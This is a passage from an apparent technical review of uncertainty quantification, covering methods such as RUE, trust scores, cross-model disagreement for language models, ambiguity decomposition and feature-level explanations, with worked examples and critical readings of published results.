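$$\sigma^2(x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x, x_i) = \bigl[\nabla f(x)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f(x_i)\bigr]^2$$

Here r is the residual, the model's error on a training case, and k measures the similarity between that case and the new input x. The gradients of f show which parameters the prediction for each case depends on, so two cases are similar if the same parameter change would alter both predictions. Large errors on similar cases raise the variance, which is the local fit criterion. The variance also rises if the prediction depends on parameters that the training data barely determine, which corresponds to the density criterion.

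The simplest model predicts the same average for everyone. The similarity k is then 1/n² for every pair of cases, and the variance is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n², which is the square of the standard error of a mean. With 100 cases and a typical residual of 10, the prediction would typically move by 1 if we collected new data.

Similarity in this sense doesn't have to be local. If the model is a straight line through the origin, a training case at x = 10 counts 100 times as much as one at x = 1, even if the new input is at x = 1, because the case at x = 10 does more to determine the slope. RUE then measures how far the line would move, and may not detect that the line fits badly near the new input.

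Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard data sets, with small neural networks that predicted numbers such as house prices or the strength of concrete. They compared it with the density of the training data and with the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature but not the residuals. RUE was better at detecting large errors on most data sets and for most definitions of a large error. It did not always work, though. On the power plant data, every method had an AUROC below 0.56.

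RUE also gives no useful signal when a network fits every training case exactly, because all the residuals are then zero, and so is the variance for any new input. It is hard to apply to large networks too, because the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. Approximations exist, but Schulam and Saria left testing them to later work.

### Checking a clinical risk model against a second one

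Another way to find unreliable predictions is to compare the model with a different kind of model built from the same data. The trust score, which dates from 2018, uses a nearest-neighbour classifier for this. After removing outliers from each class of the training data, one divides the new case's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the predicted class:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

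If these distances are 6 and 2, the score is 3. A score below 1 means the case is closer to a class the model did not predict.

Hospitals often can't calculate a trust score because they don't have the patient records behind a published risk model. Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, designed an unreliability score that needs only summary statistics. They calculate the average of each feature and the covariances between features, separately for patients who died and patients who survived. From these figures, they simulate at least a million patients of each kind and run them all through the risk model. The relative likelihood β is how much more common a given predicted risk ŷ is among the simulated deaths than among the simulated survivors. With p for the overall death rate, Bayes' rule gives a second estimate of the risk, and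 the unreliability score U is its distance from the first:

$$U = \left|\frac{\beta p}{\beta p + 1 - p} - \hat y\right|$$

Suppose that 7.5% of patients die and the model predicts a risk of 0.40 for one patient. If this prediction is 14 times as common among simulated deaths as among simulated survivors, the second estimate is 0.53 and U is 0.13.

Myers and colleagues tested this on GRACE, an international registry of 43,063 heart patients. The GRACE risk score predicts whether a patient will die within six months of a heart attack or a related emergency. The researchers built the second model from 13,777 patients and tested the score on the other 29,286. In the 1% of predictions with the highest unreliability (U above 0.11), the risk score underestimated deaths, and its Brier score was worse than for other patients. To account for different death rates, this comparison divides each group's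 Brier score by the score from giving every patient the group's average risk. The AUROC, which measures how well the risk score separates patients who died from those who survived, was also lower.

The 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores also had underestimated risks, but their adjusted Brier score and AUROC were similar to everyone else's.

In a second test, the outcome was a stroke in hospital. The 1% of patients with the highest unreliability again had a lower AUROC. Their average error was also larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. The patients with the lowest trust had smaller errors and a higher AUROC than the rest. These results are fragile because only 85 of 16,618 patients had a stroke, and even 1% of the full data set is only 166 people.

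A more basic limitation of the unreliability score is that two patients with the same predicted risk always have the same score. Myers and colleagues first define it by comparing two predictions from all of a patient's features, but they use a version that depends only on the predicted risk because it is easier to calculate. Like a calibration check, this version can show that predictions near 0.40 tend to be too low, but not which patients at 0.40 are unusual.

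This may also explain part of the drop in AUROC. The most unreliable 1% could all come from a few narrow ranges of predicted risk, and no model can separate patients well within a narrow range. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not show that an estimate is reliable, because both models can agree on a poor estimate when the available features contain little information about a patient's risk.

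### Ensembles and equally accurate models

Developers who can afford to train several models can measure disagreement directly. In a deep ensemble, they train neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average the predictions. Schulam and Saria compared published results for deep ensembles with RUE on their eight data sets. The measure was the negative log-likelihood, which for a normal predictive distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

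$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Lower scores are better. A large error y − μ raises the score more when σ is small, but a needlessly large σ also raises it. Deep ensembles did better than RUE on all eight data sets, with leads ranging from narrow on wine quality (0.93 against 1.01) to wide on the resistance of yacht hulls (1.18 against 3.02). Part of that lead may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates, because averaging several networks can improve both. Schulam and Saria also used the same training settings throughout, and suspect that tuning them for each data set would have improved RUE's results.

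Ensembles can also reveal decisions that depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose two models each make the wrong decision about 10 of 100 loan applicants. They may disagree about as many as 20 applicants, yet the lender can't use accuracy to choose between them. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. An applicant among those 20 might get a loan only because of the random seed the developers used.

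When two models are equally accurate on the same yes-or-no decisions, each is right in exactly half of the cases where they disagree, so switching models wouldn't help the lender. The lender could instead send those applications to a human, who may have information that neither model used.

This reasoning fails if one model is much better than the other, because the better model is usually right when they disagree. Some methods, such as PCS-UQ, therefore discard models that predict poorly before measuring how far the others differ.

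### Language models from different developers

Training even one extra large language model is usually too expensive. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) instead uses five existing open models of similar size (seven to nine billion parameters), each from a different developer. The method needs only the text of the models' answers.

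They convert each answer into a vector and calculate how similar the answers are. Self-similarity is the average similarity among one model's own answers to the same question. Cross-similarity is the average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers. Model disagreement is the difference between them:

$$\underbrace{1 - S_{\text{self}}}_{\text{scatter of repeated answers}} + \underbrace{S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{model disagreement}} = \underbrace{1 - S_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}}$$

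A model that always gives the same answer has a self-similarity of 1 and no scatter. If its average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.6, disagreement and total uncertainty are both 0.4. Self-similarity cancels out of the total, so the total measures only how much the model's answers differ from the others'.

Hamidieh and colleagues used 100 questions from each of ten tasks. To keep the cost equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. The AUROC values for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models, were as follows for six of the tasks:

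| Task | Scatter | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from German (WMT16) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The total had the highest average on every task. The gains on translation and conversation are based on very few errors, since each model answered 91 to 97% of those questions correctly. HotpotQA provides firmer evidence because the models got roughly a third of its questions wrong. If a user rejected the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the rest would be correct if the answers were ranked by the total, compared with 66.2% if they were ranked by scatter.

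Disagreement between models was most useful where repeating the question to one model fails to reveal its errors. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of cases in which a model's answers varied least, with nearly the same answer every time. Within this group, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. A user who gets the same answer ten times from one model can therefore still learn something by asking a different one.

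Used alone, disagreement between models can be a worse signal of uncertainty than chance. Llama was the most accurate of the five models in mathematics, with 69% of answers correct, but its AUROC for disagreement was only 0.35. Qwen was by far the best at summarizing news articles, and its AUROC was 0.31. The other models often contradicted Llama and Qwen when those two were right. Across the tasks, disagreement worked better when the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72).

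It also works badly when a question has many good answers. Two accurate summaries of an article can emphasize different facts, and the method would count the difference as uncertainty. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for tasks with one correct answer, such as factual questions.

The five models are small and old by current standards, but the method also helped with two larger ones. On short factual questions, the total had a higher AUROC than scatter for both GPT-4o (0.70 against 0.59) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.58 against 0.53), although 0.58 is still close to chance.

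### Errors that models share

Hamidieh and colleagues point to the variety of acceptable answers to explain the weak results on TruthfulQA. All five models may also have learned some of the same false answers, because the questions concern misconceptions that are common in human writing. The researchers acknowledge that models with similar training data can agree too much, which makes uncertainty look lower than it is.

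How much this matters depends on how often the models are wrong together. The table shows four possibilities for two models that make yes-or-no predictions and are each 90% accurate:

| Both wrong | Models disagree | Accuracy when they agree | Share of each model's errors that disagreement reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 6% | 8% | 93.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

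If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and agreement is strong evidence that a prediction is right. If both are wrong in 6% of cases, agreement raises accuracy only from 90% to 93.5%. Developers can estimate how often both models are wrong by testing them on cases with known answers.

A larger ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Suppose M models predict a number, their errors average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Then

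$$\text{variance between models} = (1-\rho)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error variance of their average} = \rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{M}$$

If ten temperature models each have a typical error of 2 °C, and the correlation between their errors is 0.75, their forecasts will typically differ from their average by about 1 °C, but the average will have a typical error of 1.8 °C. With 1,000 models, the average would still have a typical error of 1.7 °C. The spread between the models doesn't include the error they all share.

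Mistakes in the training labels can also make local fit misleading. Suppose a hospital often recorded heart attacks in young women as anxiety. A model trained on these records would predict a low risk of heart attack for such patients, and it would appear accurate because its predictions matched the records of similar cases. Models trained on bootstrap samples, like the networks in an ensemble, would learn from the same mistakes and agree that the risk was low. The next young woman with a heart attack would also have many similar cases in the data, so her distance from the training data would not reveal the error.

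## Telling users why the model is uncertain

A user who knows that a model is uncertain still has to decide what to do, and the right response depends on the cause. The user may need to clarify an ambiguous question, look up a missing fact or, if a patient's record lacks an important measurement, order a test. The wrong response wastes effort, because rewording a question, for example, won't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Some methods try to identify the cause by dividing the uncertainty between sources such as ambiguity and missing knowledge, while others divide it among the features of the input.

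### Comparing answers to clarified questions

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) detect ambiguous questions by comparing answers to different clarifications. A language model writes several clarified versions of a question and answers each one several times. For "Who is the president of this country?", one version might specify the United States and another France. If the answers differ between versions but agree within each one, the original question was ambiguous. If they differ within a version, some uncertainty remains even after clarification.

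The calculation uses the earlier entropy formula with clarifications in place of models. D is now the part of the uncertainty between clarifications, which suggests ambiguity instead of a knowledge gap, and the average entropy is the part within them. With two clarifications, three simple cases give these values in nats:

| Question | What the model answers | Total | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
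| Ambiguous | One name for each country | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Clear | The same two names, equally often, for both versions | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ambiguous | Two names, equally often, for each country | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The total is the same in the top two rows, but one user should specify a country and the other should consult another source.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people have labelled questions as ambiguous or clear. GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. The part of the uncertainty that came from differences between clarifications detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of repeated answers. The comparison isn't quite even, since only the new method used GPT-4. When a small Llama model trained on AmbigQA wrote the clarifications instead,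 the AUROC was still 0.671.

It rose to 0.898 when the researchers used the dataset's own clarifications, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the possible readings. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after someone reads one or more Wikipedia pages. A model with no information about a film's remake can't prompt the user to specify which version they mean, so a knowledge gap can hide an ambiguity.

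A knowledge gap can also look like ambiguity. Suppose a model produces a different made-up date every time someone asks about an obscure battle. Ten answers to each of two versions of the question would give 20 different dates, and the part of the uncertainty attributed to differences between clarifications would be 0.693 nats even if the question was clear. More answers per version would reduce this error.

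Hou and colleagues propose showing the clarifications to the user as options when the uncertainty that comes from differences between them passes a threshold. A system can also clarify only the instruction or only the question to find out which of the two is unclear.

### A profile of four sources

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, divide uncertainty more finely. Their system paraphrases a question, clarifies each paraphrase, answers it and then checks the answer. Each step provides an estimate for one source. To validate the estimates, they had four small open models answer each question 32 times and tried to detect the questions with less than 70% correct answers. These are the average AUROC values for everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), arithmetic (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA):

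| Source | Estimate | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult wording | Difference in words between the question and its paraphrases | 0.514 | 0.611 | 0.504 |
| Ambiguity | Difference in meaning between paraphrases and clarified versions | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.448 |
| Knowledge gap | Entropy of the checked answers | 0.868 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Slips while answering | Difference between first and checked answers | 0.552 | 0.837 | 0.717 |

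The ambiguity estimate performed close to chance. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the questions being short and clear. That is plausible, but it means the test could not show whether the estimate works.

The high values for the knowledge gap are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a question receives many different answers, the share of correct ones can't be high, whatever the reason for the variation. The test shows that this entropy predicts poor accuracy, but not that missing knowledge caused the errors.

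The estimate for difficult wording doesn't use the model's answers, so a paraphraser that changes many words will raise it even if every version gets the same answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not separate the sources completely. They found the profiles useful for a more modest purpose, choosing an uncertainty method for a new task. Matching methods to tasks by their profiles scored 0.966 on average on a ranking score where 1 is a perfect order, compared with 0.931 for a random order.

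### How ordinary signals behave when the source changes

Testing whether a signal responds to a particular source of uncertainty requires questions for which that source is known. Goloburda and colleagues used their 539 sets of three related questions to compare 20 existing methods on three open models. They scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much rejecting the most uncertain outputs first improves accuracy. A PRR of 0 means the method does no better than random rejection, and a PRR of 1 means it rejects every error before any correct output.

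The table shows averages over the three models for five of the methods. The ambiguous setting mixes underspecified questions with clear ones to test whether a signal can distinguish them.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (how much probability lies near the main answer in meaning) | 0.600 | 0.473 | 0.443 | 0.400 |
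| Semantic entropy (entropy of answers grouped by meaning) | 0.583 | 0.551 | 0.451 | 0.439 |
| Average entropy of the tokens | 0.575 | 0.536 | 0.430 | 0.413 |
| Probability stated by the model | 0.479 | 0.313 | 0.463 | 0.343 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.455 | 0.440 | 0.473 | 0.514 |

Of these five methods, semantic density had the highest average on questions with one right answer, and counting the different meanings had the lowest. The order reversed when the test also included ambiguous questions. A developer who chose a method by testing it on ordinary quiz questions could therefore pick a poor one for real users, who often leave out details.

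A model can appear uncertain when a question has several right answers, because they share the probability. If it names ten desert animals equally often, each answer has a probability of 0.1 and an uncertainty of ln 10 = 2.3 nats, although all ten are correct. An ambiguous question can make the model appear certain, because it may settle on one reading and repeat the same answer every time.

The three models asked for clarification on only 0 to 3.5% of the underspecified questions, perhaps partly because the prompt requested a one-sentence answer with no extra text. Goloburda and colleagues counted a direct answer to an underspecified question as an error, so about two-thirds of the outputs in the ambiguous setting were errors. A signal could do well there by responding to ambiguity alone, even if it was poor at detecting missing knowledge.

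### Adjusting the error estimate for ambiguity

If ambiguity distorts an uncertainty signal, a separate estimate of ambiguity should make errors easier to predict. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained a small network to estimate the probability a that a question is ambiguous. Two more networks then use the uncertainty signals to score how likely the answer is to be correct. One specialises in clear questions and the other in ambiguous ones, and the system weights their scores by a:

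$$\text{score} = (1-a)\,E_{\text{clear}} + a\,E_{\text{ambiguous}}$$

A second version uses a single network and adds a penalty proportional to a when deciding which answers to reject.

The penalty worked as intended on the question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers include 256, the total, and 21, the level at which the difficulty stops rising. The model gave one of the valid answers, but a predictor based on semantic entropy alone estimated a 74% chance that it was wrong. Adding the penalty reduced this estimate to almost zero.

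The researchers tested six signals on five open models. These are PRR values for one of the models, Qwen3-14B, with the pair of specialised networks. The human or machine-made labels in the datasets provide a check on the predicted ones:

| Dataset and signal | Without ambiguity | With dataset labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
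| AmbigQA, all six signals | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six signals | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Ambiguity clearly helps in some rows, but it probably doesn't explain the largest gains. For mutual information on TriviaQA, the dataset's labels made no useful difference, while the predicted probabilities nearly tripled the PRR. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a probability contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Another likely reason is that the ambiguity network learned from uncertainty signals, so its predictions carry other information about errors. Once all six signals were available, adding ambiguity raised the PRR by no more than 0.02. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the results,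 and they acknowledge that this may make the figures optimistic.

The two studies also define errors differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues count an answer as right if it fits any valid reading, whereas Goloburda and colleagues wanted the model to ask which reading the user meant. Someone who wants the total number of Pac-Man levels and gets 21 has the wrong answer for their purposes, and they could not tell this from the near-zero error estimate.

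This choice has an extreme effect on a third dataset, which contains yes-or-no questions such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Both answers count as correct when the evidence conflicts, so knowing that a question is disputed is enough to know that the model's answer will be marked right. With these labels, PRR was at least 0.945 for every signal, but a user would learn little from it about the subject of the question. It is safer to show ambiguity as a separate warning than to subtract it from the estimated chance of error.

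### Finding the features responsible

The user of a loan or clinical risk model usually has a table of features and may want to know which of them make the prediction uncertain. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method for this, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). CLUE looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model confident, whereas an ordinary counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the output.

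To keep the changes realistic, CLUE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code z and decodes it again. It searches through the codes and decodes each one into a candidate input x(z), minimizing

$$H\bigl(y \mid x(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(x(z),\, x_0\bigr)$$

CLUE explains why a model is uncertain about an input x₀ by searching for a similar input that the model is more certain about. It chooses the candidate that minimizes the sum of the model's uncertainty about the candidate and the candidate's distance from x₀. The features that differ between x₀ and the chosen candidate are the explanation. For example, if the lower part of a handwritten digit is unclear, CLUE redraws that part.

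Antorán and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people understand a model's uncertainty. Participants saw one case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then judged whether it would be certain about a third. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version of the test, which differed in how the certain case was selected. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated it, and 62% whether other people had chosen it or it was random. With a simpler method that follows the gradient of the uncertainty, they were right only 53% of the time. The test did not measure whether the explanations help people make better decisions about loans or patients.

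The explanation also depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder is too simple to reproduce some detail of the input, it will change that detail, which will then look like a cause of the uncertainty. There may also be several changes that would each make the model confident, so *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) generates a set of explanations for each input.

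### Giving each feature a share

A doctor choosing between tests would also want to know how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called egRUE, which assumes that a model is less reliable on inputs it can't reconstruct. Despite the similar name, egRUE is unrelated to Schulam and Saria's resampling method.

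The prediction network first encodes the input into a set of internal features. A decoder, trained on the same data, then tries to recover the original input from them. For each input feature j, egRUE multiplies the reconstruction error by the feature's importance to the prediction and adds up the results:

$$\text{egRUE}(x) = \sum_{j} \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j|, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

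Here x̂ is the reconstructed input. The importance φ comes from expected gradients, which compares the input with training cases and multiplies each feature's difference by how fast the prediction changes with that feature. A feature with a weight of 0.6 and a reconstruction error of 0.8 would contribute 0.48.

In Wang and colleagues' main example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smokes and drinks. "Smoker" contributed 0.48 (52%) of the total uncertainty of 0.916, followed by sex (0.24), alcohol (0.11) and age (0.07). An oncologist concluded that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that the doctor needed to know how much the man smoked.

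This conclusion is sensible, but it came from the oncologist's medical knowledge. The figure of 0.48 means only that "smoker" matters to the prediction and that the decoder reconstructed it badly. Sex had the second-largest share, but testing it further would not help. The man's body mass index contributed 0.00, although 17.7 counts as underweight and a doctor might well want to ask about weight loss.

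Wang and colleagues report that egRUE consistently outperformed existing methods on four medical datasets. Their results for the two cancer datasets are less clear when one compares it with the plain entropy of the model's prediction:

| | Lung, egRUE | Lung, entropy | Colorectal, egRUE | Colorectal, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the model's error | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
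| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Error rate among outputs with low uncertainty | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

On the colorectal data, entropy correlated more strongly with error than egRUE did, and egRUE had no advantage in AUROC. On the lung data, egRUE's correlation was only 0.012 higher than entropy's, while the reported variation was more than 0.1 for both methods.

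The importance weights seem to help. Without them, the correlation with error fell from 0.688 to 0.589 on the lung data and from 0.602 to 0.542 on the colorectal data. In another test on the colorectal data, the researchers removed the features with the largest contributions and retrained the model. Its AUROC was higher and more stable than when they chose the features by unweighted reconstruction error. The model could therefore work without those features, but that doesn't show that measuring them more precisely would improve its predictions.

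egRUE had its clearest advantage in recognizing unfamiliar images. It distinguished retinal scans from another source with an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.742 for the best alternative. A large reconstruction error means that an input is unlike the training data, so egRUE is partly a measure of distributional deviation. The test sets for detecting errors on images also included scans from other sources, which probably favoured it. For a familiar patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, the reconstruction error could be small even though the right diagnosis is unclear.

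### Can the sources be separated?

A single prediction doesn't contain enough information to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If half of the people asking the question mean one thing and half mean the other, the prediction matches the true distribution p exactly. If the question is clear and has one right answer, the model has a large knowledge gap. One can measure this gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and the prediction q:

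$$\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = (0.5,\ 0.5)\\ 0.693 & \text{if } p = (1,\ 0)\end{cases}$$

Both cases produce the same prediction, so its entropy can't be used to tell them apart. If the question is known to have a single right answer, only the second case is possible.

In a 2025 proof cited by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues make a similar point about more elaborate signals. Signals based on repeated answers or ensembles are guaranteed to correlate with a knowledge gap only when there is no ambiguity, and their performance fell almost to chance on ambiguous questions. This is a stronger objection than the incoherencies Wimmer and colleagues found in the entropy formula, because replacing entropy with another measure wouldn't solve the problem.

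Clarification can help because it adds information about the possible readings. The uncertainty that remains afterward is not always a knowledge gap. "Will this fair coin land heads?" is a clear question, and no further knowledge would improve on a model's even odds, yet all 0.693 nats of uncertainty would remain after clarification. Hou and colleagues treat the remainder as a knowledge gap only by assuming that ambiguity is the sole source of irreducible uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

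Uncertainty from missing measurements doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the split depends on which features the model receives, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out. In the lung cancer example, adding more patients with only a yes-or-no entry for smoking would not remove the uncertainty, but recording cigarettes per day might reduce it.

Wang and colleagues' model can't estimate the value of that measurement because it has no data on how the measurement relates to the disease. Suppose that smokers like this man have a 5% risk of lung cancer on average, and that half are light smokers with a 1% risk and half are heavy smokers with a 9% risk. Learning how much he smokes would reduce the entropy of the prediction from 0.199 to 0.179 nats on average. If he turned out to be a heavy smoker, the entropy would rise to 0.303 nats, but the doctor would have a better reason to order a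 scan.

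## How well the signals track actual error

Dividing a model's uncertainty between sources or features helps a user only if the uncertainty is related to the model's errors. Researchers can test whether wrong outputs tend to have a stronger signal than correct ones, whether the signal's value matches the size of the errors, and whether the signal adds information beyond the confidence score. Many signals do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

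### The three tests on 1,000 outputs

In the invented example from the first section, 1,000 outputs all had a confidence score of 0.9, and rewording the input changed 200 of them. If we use "unstable" as a warning, it catches 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly marks 140 of the 900 correct outputs. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC depends only on these two shares:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{100} - \tfrac{140}{900}\right) = 0.72$$

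The confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for every output.

AUROC doesn't show what a user would gain by rejecting outputs, but a risk-coverage curve does. Coverage is the share of outputs the user accepts, and risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Rejecting the 200 unstable outputs lowers coverage to 80% and risk from 10% to 5%. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower value is better:

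| Ranking by | AUROC | Risk at 80% coverage | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.50 | 10% | 0.100 |
| Stable before unstable | 0.72 | 5% | 0.055 |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 1.00 | 0% | 0.005 |

The prediction rejection ratio from the previous section is a rescaled version of this kind of area. For the "unstable" flag, it would be 0.47.

A flag marks an output as unstable without giving a probability of error. If a developer displayed it as "50% chance of error", the ranking would stay the same, but the figure would be wrong, since only 60 of the 200 unstable outputs (30%) are errors.

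For added information, let S be the confidence score and U the signal. The signal adds information if, for some values s and u,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid S=s,\ U=u) \neq P(\text{correct} \mid S=s)$$

If the score is calibrated, the right-hand side is s. In the example it is 0.9, while the left-hand side is 0.95 for stable outputs and 0.70 for unstable ones. Checking calibration separately within each signal group is therefore a way to run this test. Across all 1,000 outputs, the gap between score and accuracy is zero, but the average gap within the groups is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the score is not calibrated, each group should be compared with the observed accuracy at that score, because otherwise ordinary miscalibration would look like a contribution from the signal.

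A signal can rank errors well without adding information beyond the confidence score. One minus the confidence score, for example, has exactly the same AUROC as the score itself. Any other function of the prediction alone also adds no information, including the unreliability score tested on the GRACE heart patients.

The test also needs a lot of data. If developers divide 1,000 outputs among ten score bins and two signal groups, each of the 20 cells contains an average of 50 outputs. An accuracy of 90% in a cell of that size has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

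### Signals against the plain confidence score

In a large comparison, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that the plain confidence score is hard to beat for image classifiers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, they objected that four research fields were trying to detect wrong outputs but tested their methods separately. Studies of unfamiliar inputs, for example, gave a detector credit for flagging an unusual image even if the classifier had labelled it correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested methods from all four fields on six collections of images and judged each method by how well it detected the classifier's errors.

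Some methods also change the classifier, so the methods were compared by the area under the risk-coverage curve. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a baseline that averages the confidence score over many runs with random parts of the network switched off, but this averaging also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average risk was 6.7% for the baseline and 7.3% for ConfidNet. The higher AUROC was therefore misleading, since a user would have accepted more wrong outputs with ConfidNet.

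The results below are for a vision transformer. They compare the highest class probability with the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and each figure is the average risk over all levels of coverage:

| Test images | Class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| BREEDS (broad classes), familiar subtypes | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| BREEDS, new subtypes of the same classes | 10.5% | 15.9% |
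| CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, blurred or otherwise corrupted | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, mixed with classes from CIFAR-100 | 19.2% | 18.5% |

The distance did slightly better only when the test included entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the simple baselines across all the tests. On BREEDS, all the methods left much more risk on new subtypes than on familiar ones, partly because the classifier made more errors on the new ones.

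Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the baseline confidence score look worse than it is. With standard 32-bit numbers, 82% of the vision transformer's top probabilities on CIFAR-10 were rounded to exactly 1, which erased the order among them. With 64-bit numbers, AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.95. A new signal could therefore seem to outperform the confidence score only because the score was rounded.

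In theory, if ambiguity can be separated from missing knowledge, mutual information between runs should work best on unfamiliar images and average entropy on familiar ones. Average entropy generally did better on familiar images, but mutual information had no matching advantage on unfamiliar ones.

The benchmark dates from 2022 and covers only image classifiers. Later work has added exceptions to its main finding but has not overturned it. For example, Yan and Weng found that distance to the decision boundary was better than the confidence score on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. The benchmark also compares signals as alternatives, but a signal that does worse than the confidence score can still add information to it. The "unstable" flag would be useful alongside a score with an AUROC of 0.8 if it separated right from wrong among outputs with the same score.

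### Spread and error in weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have the most developed test of whether the size of an uncertainty signal matches the size of the error, because they make predictions every day and soon learn what happened. They can't measure the current state of the atmosphere exactly, so they run the forecast many times from slightly different starting states. The average of these runs is the ensemble mean, and their standard deviation is the spread.

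In an ideal ensemble, the observed weather y would be just like one more member. Suppose the M members and the observation are independent draws from the same distribution with variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean then comes from two sources, the variation in the weather itself and the fact that a mean of M members is not exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\bar x)^2\bigr] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

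Averaged over many forecasts, the mean squared error should therefore equal (M + 1)/M times the mean ensemble variance. If ten members have a variance of 4 (a spread of 2 °C), the mean squared error should be 4.4, which is a typical error of 2.1 °C. With 50 members, the typical error should exceed the spread by only 1%.

*GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather ensemble from Google DeepMind, turns this relation into a spread-skill ratio:

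$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\;\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}$$

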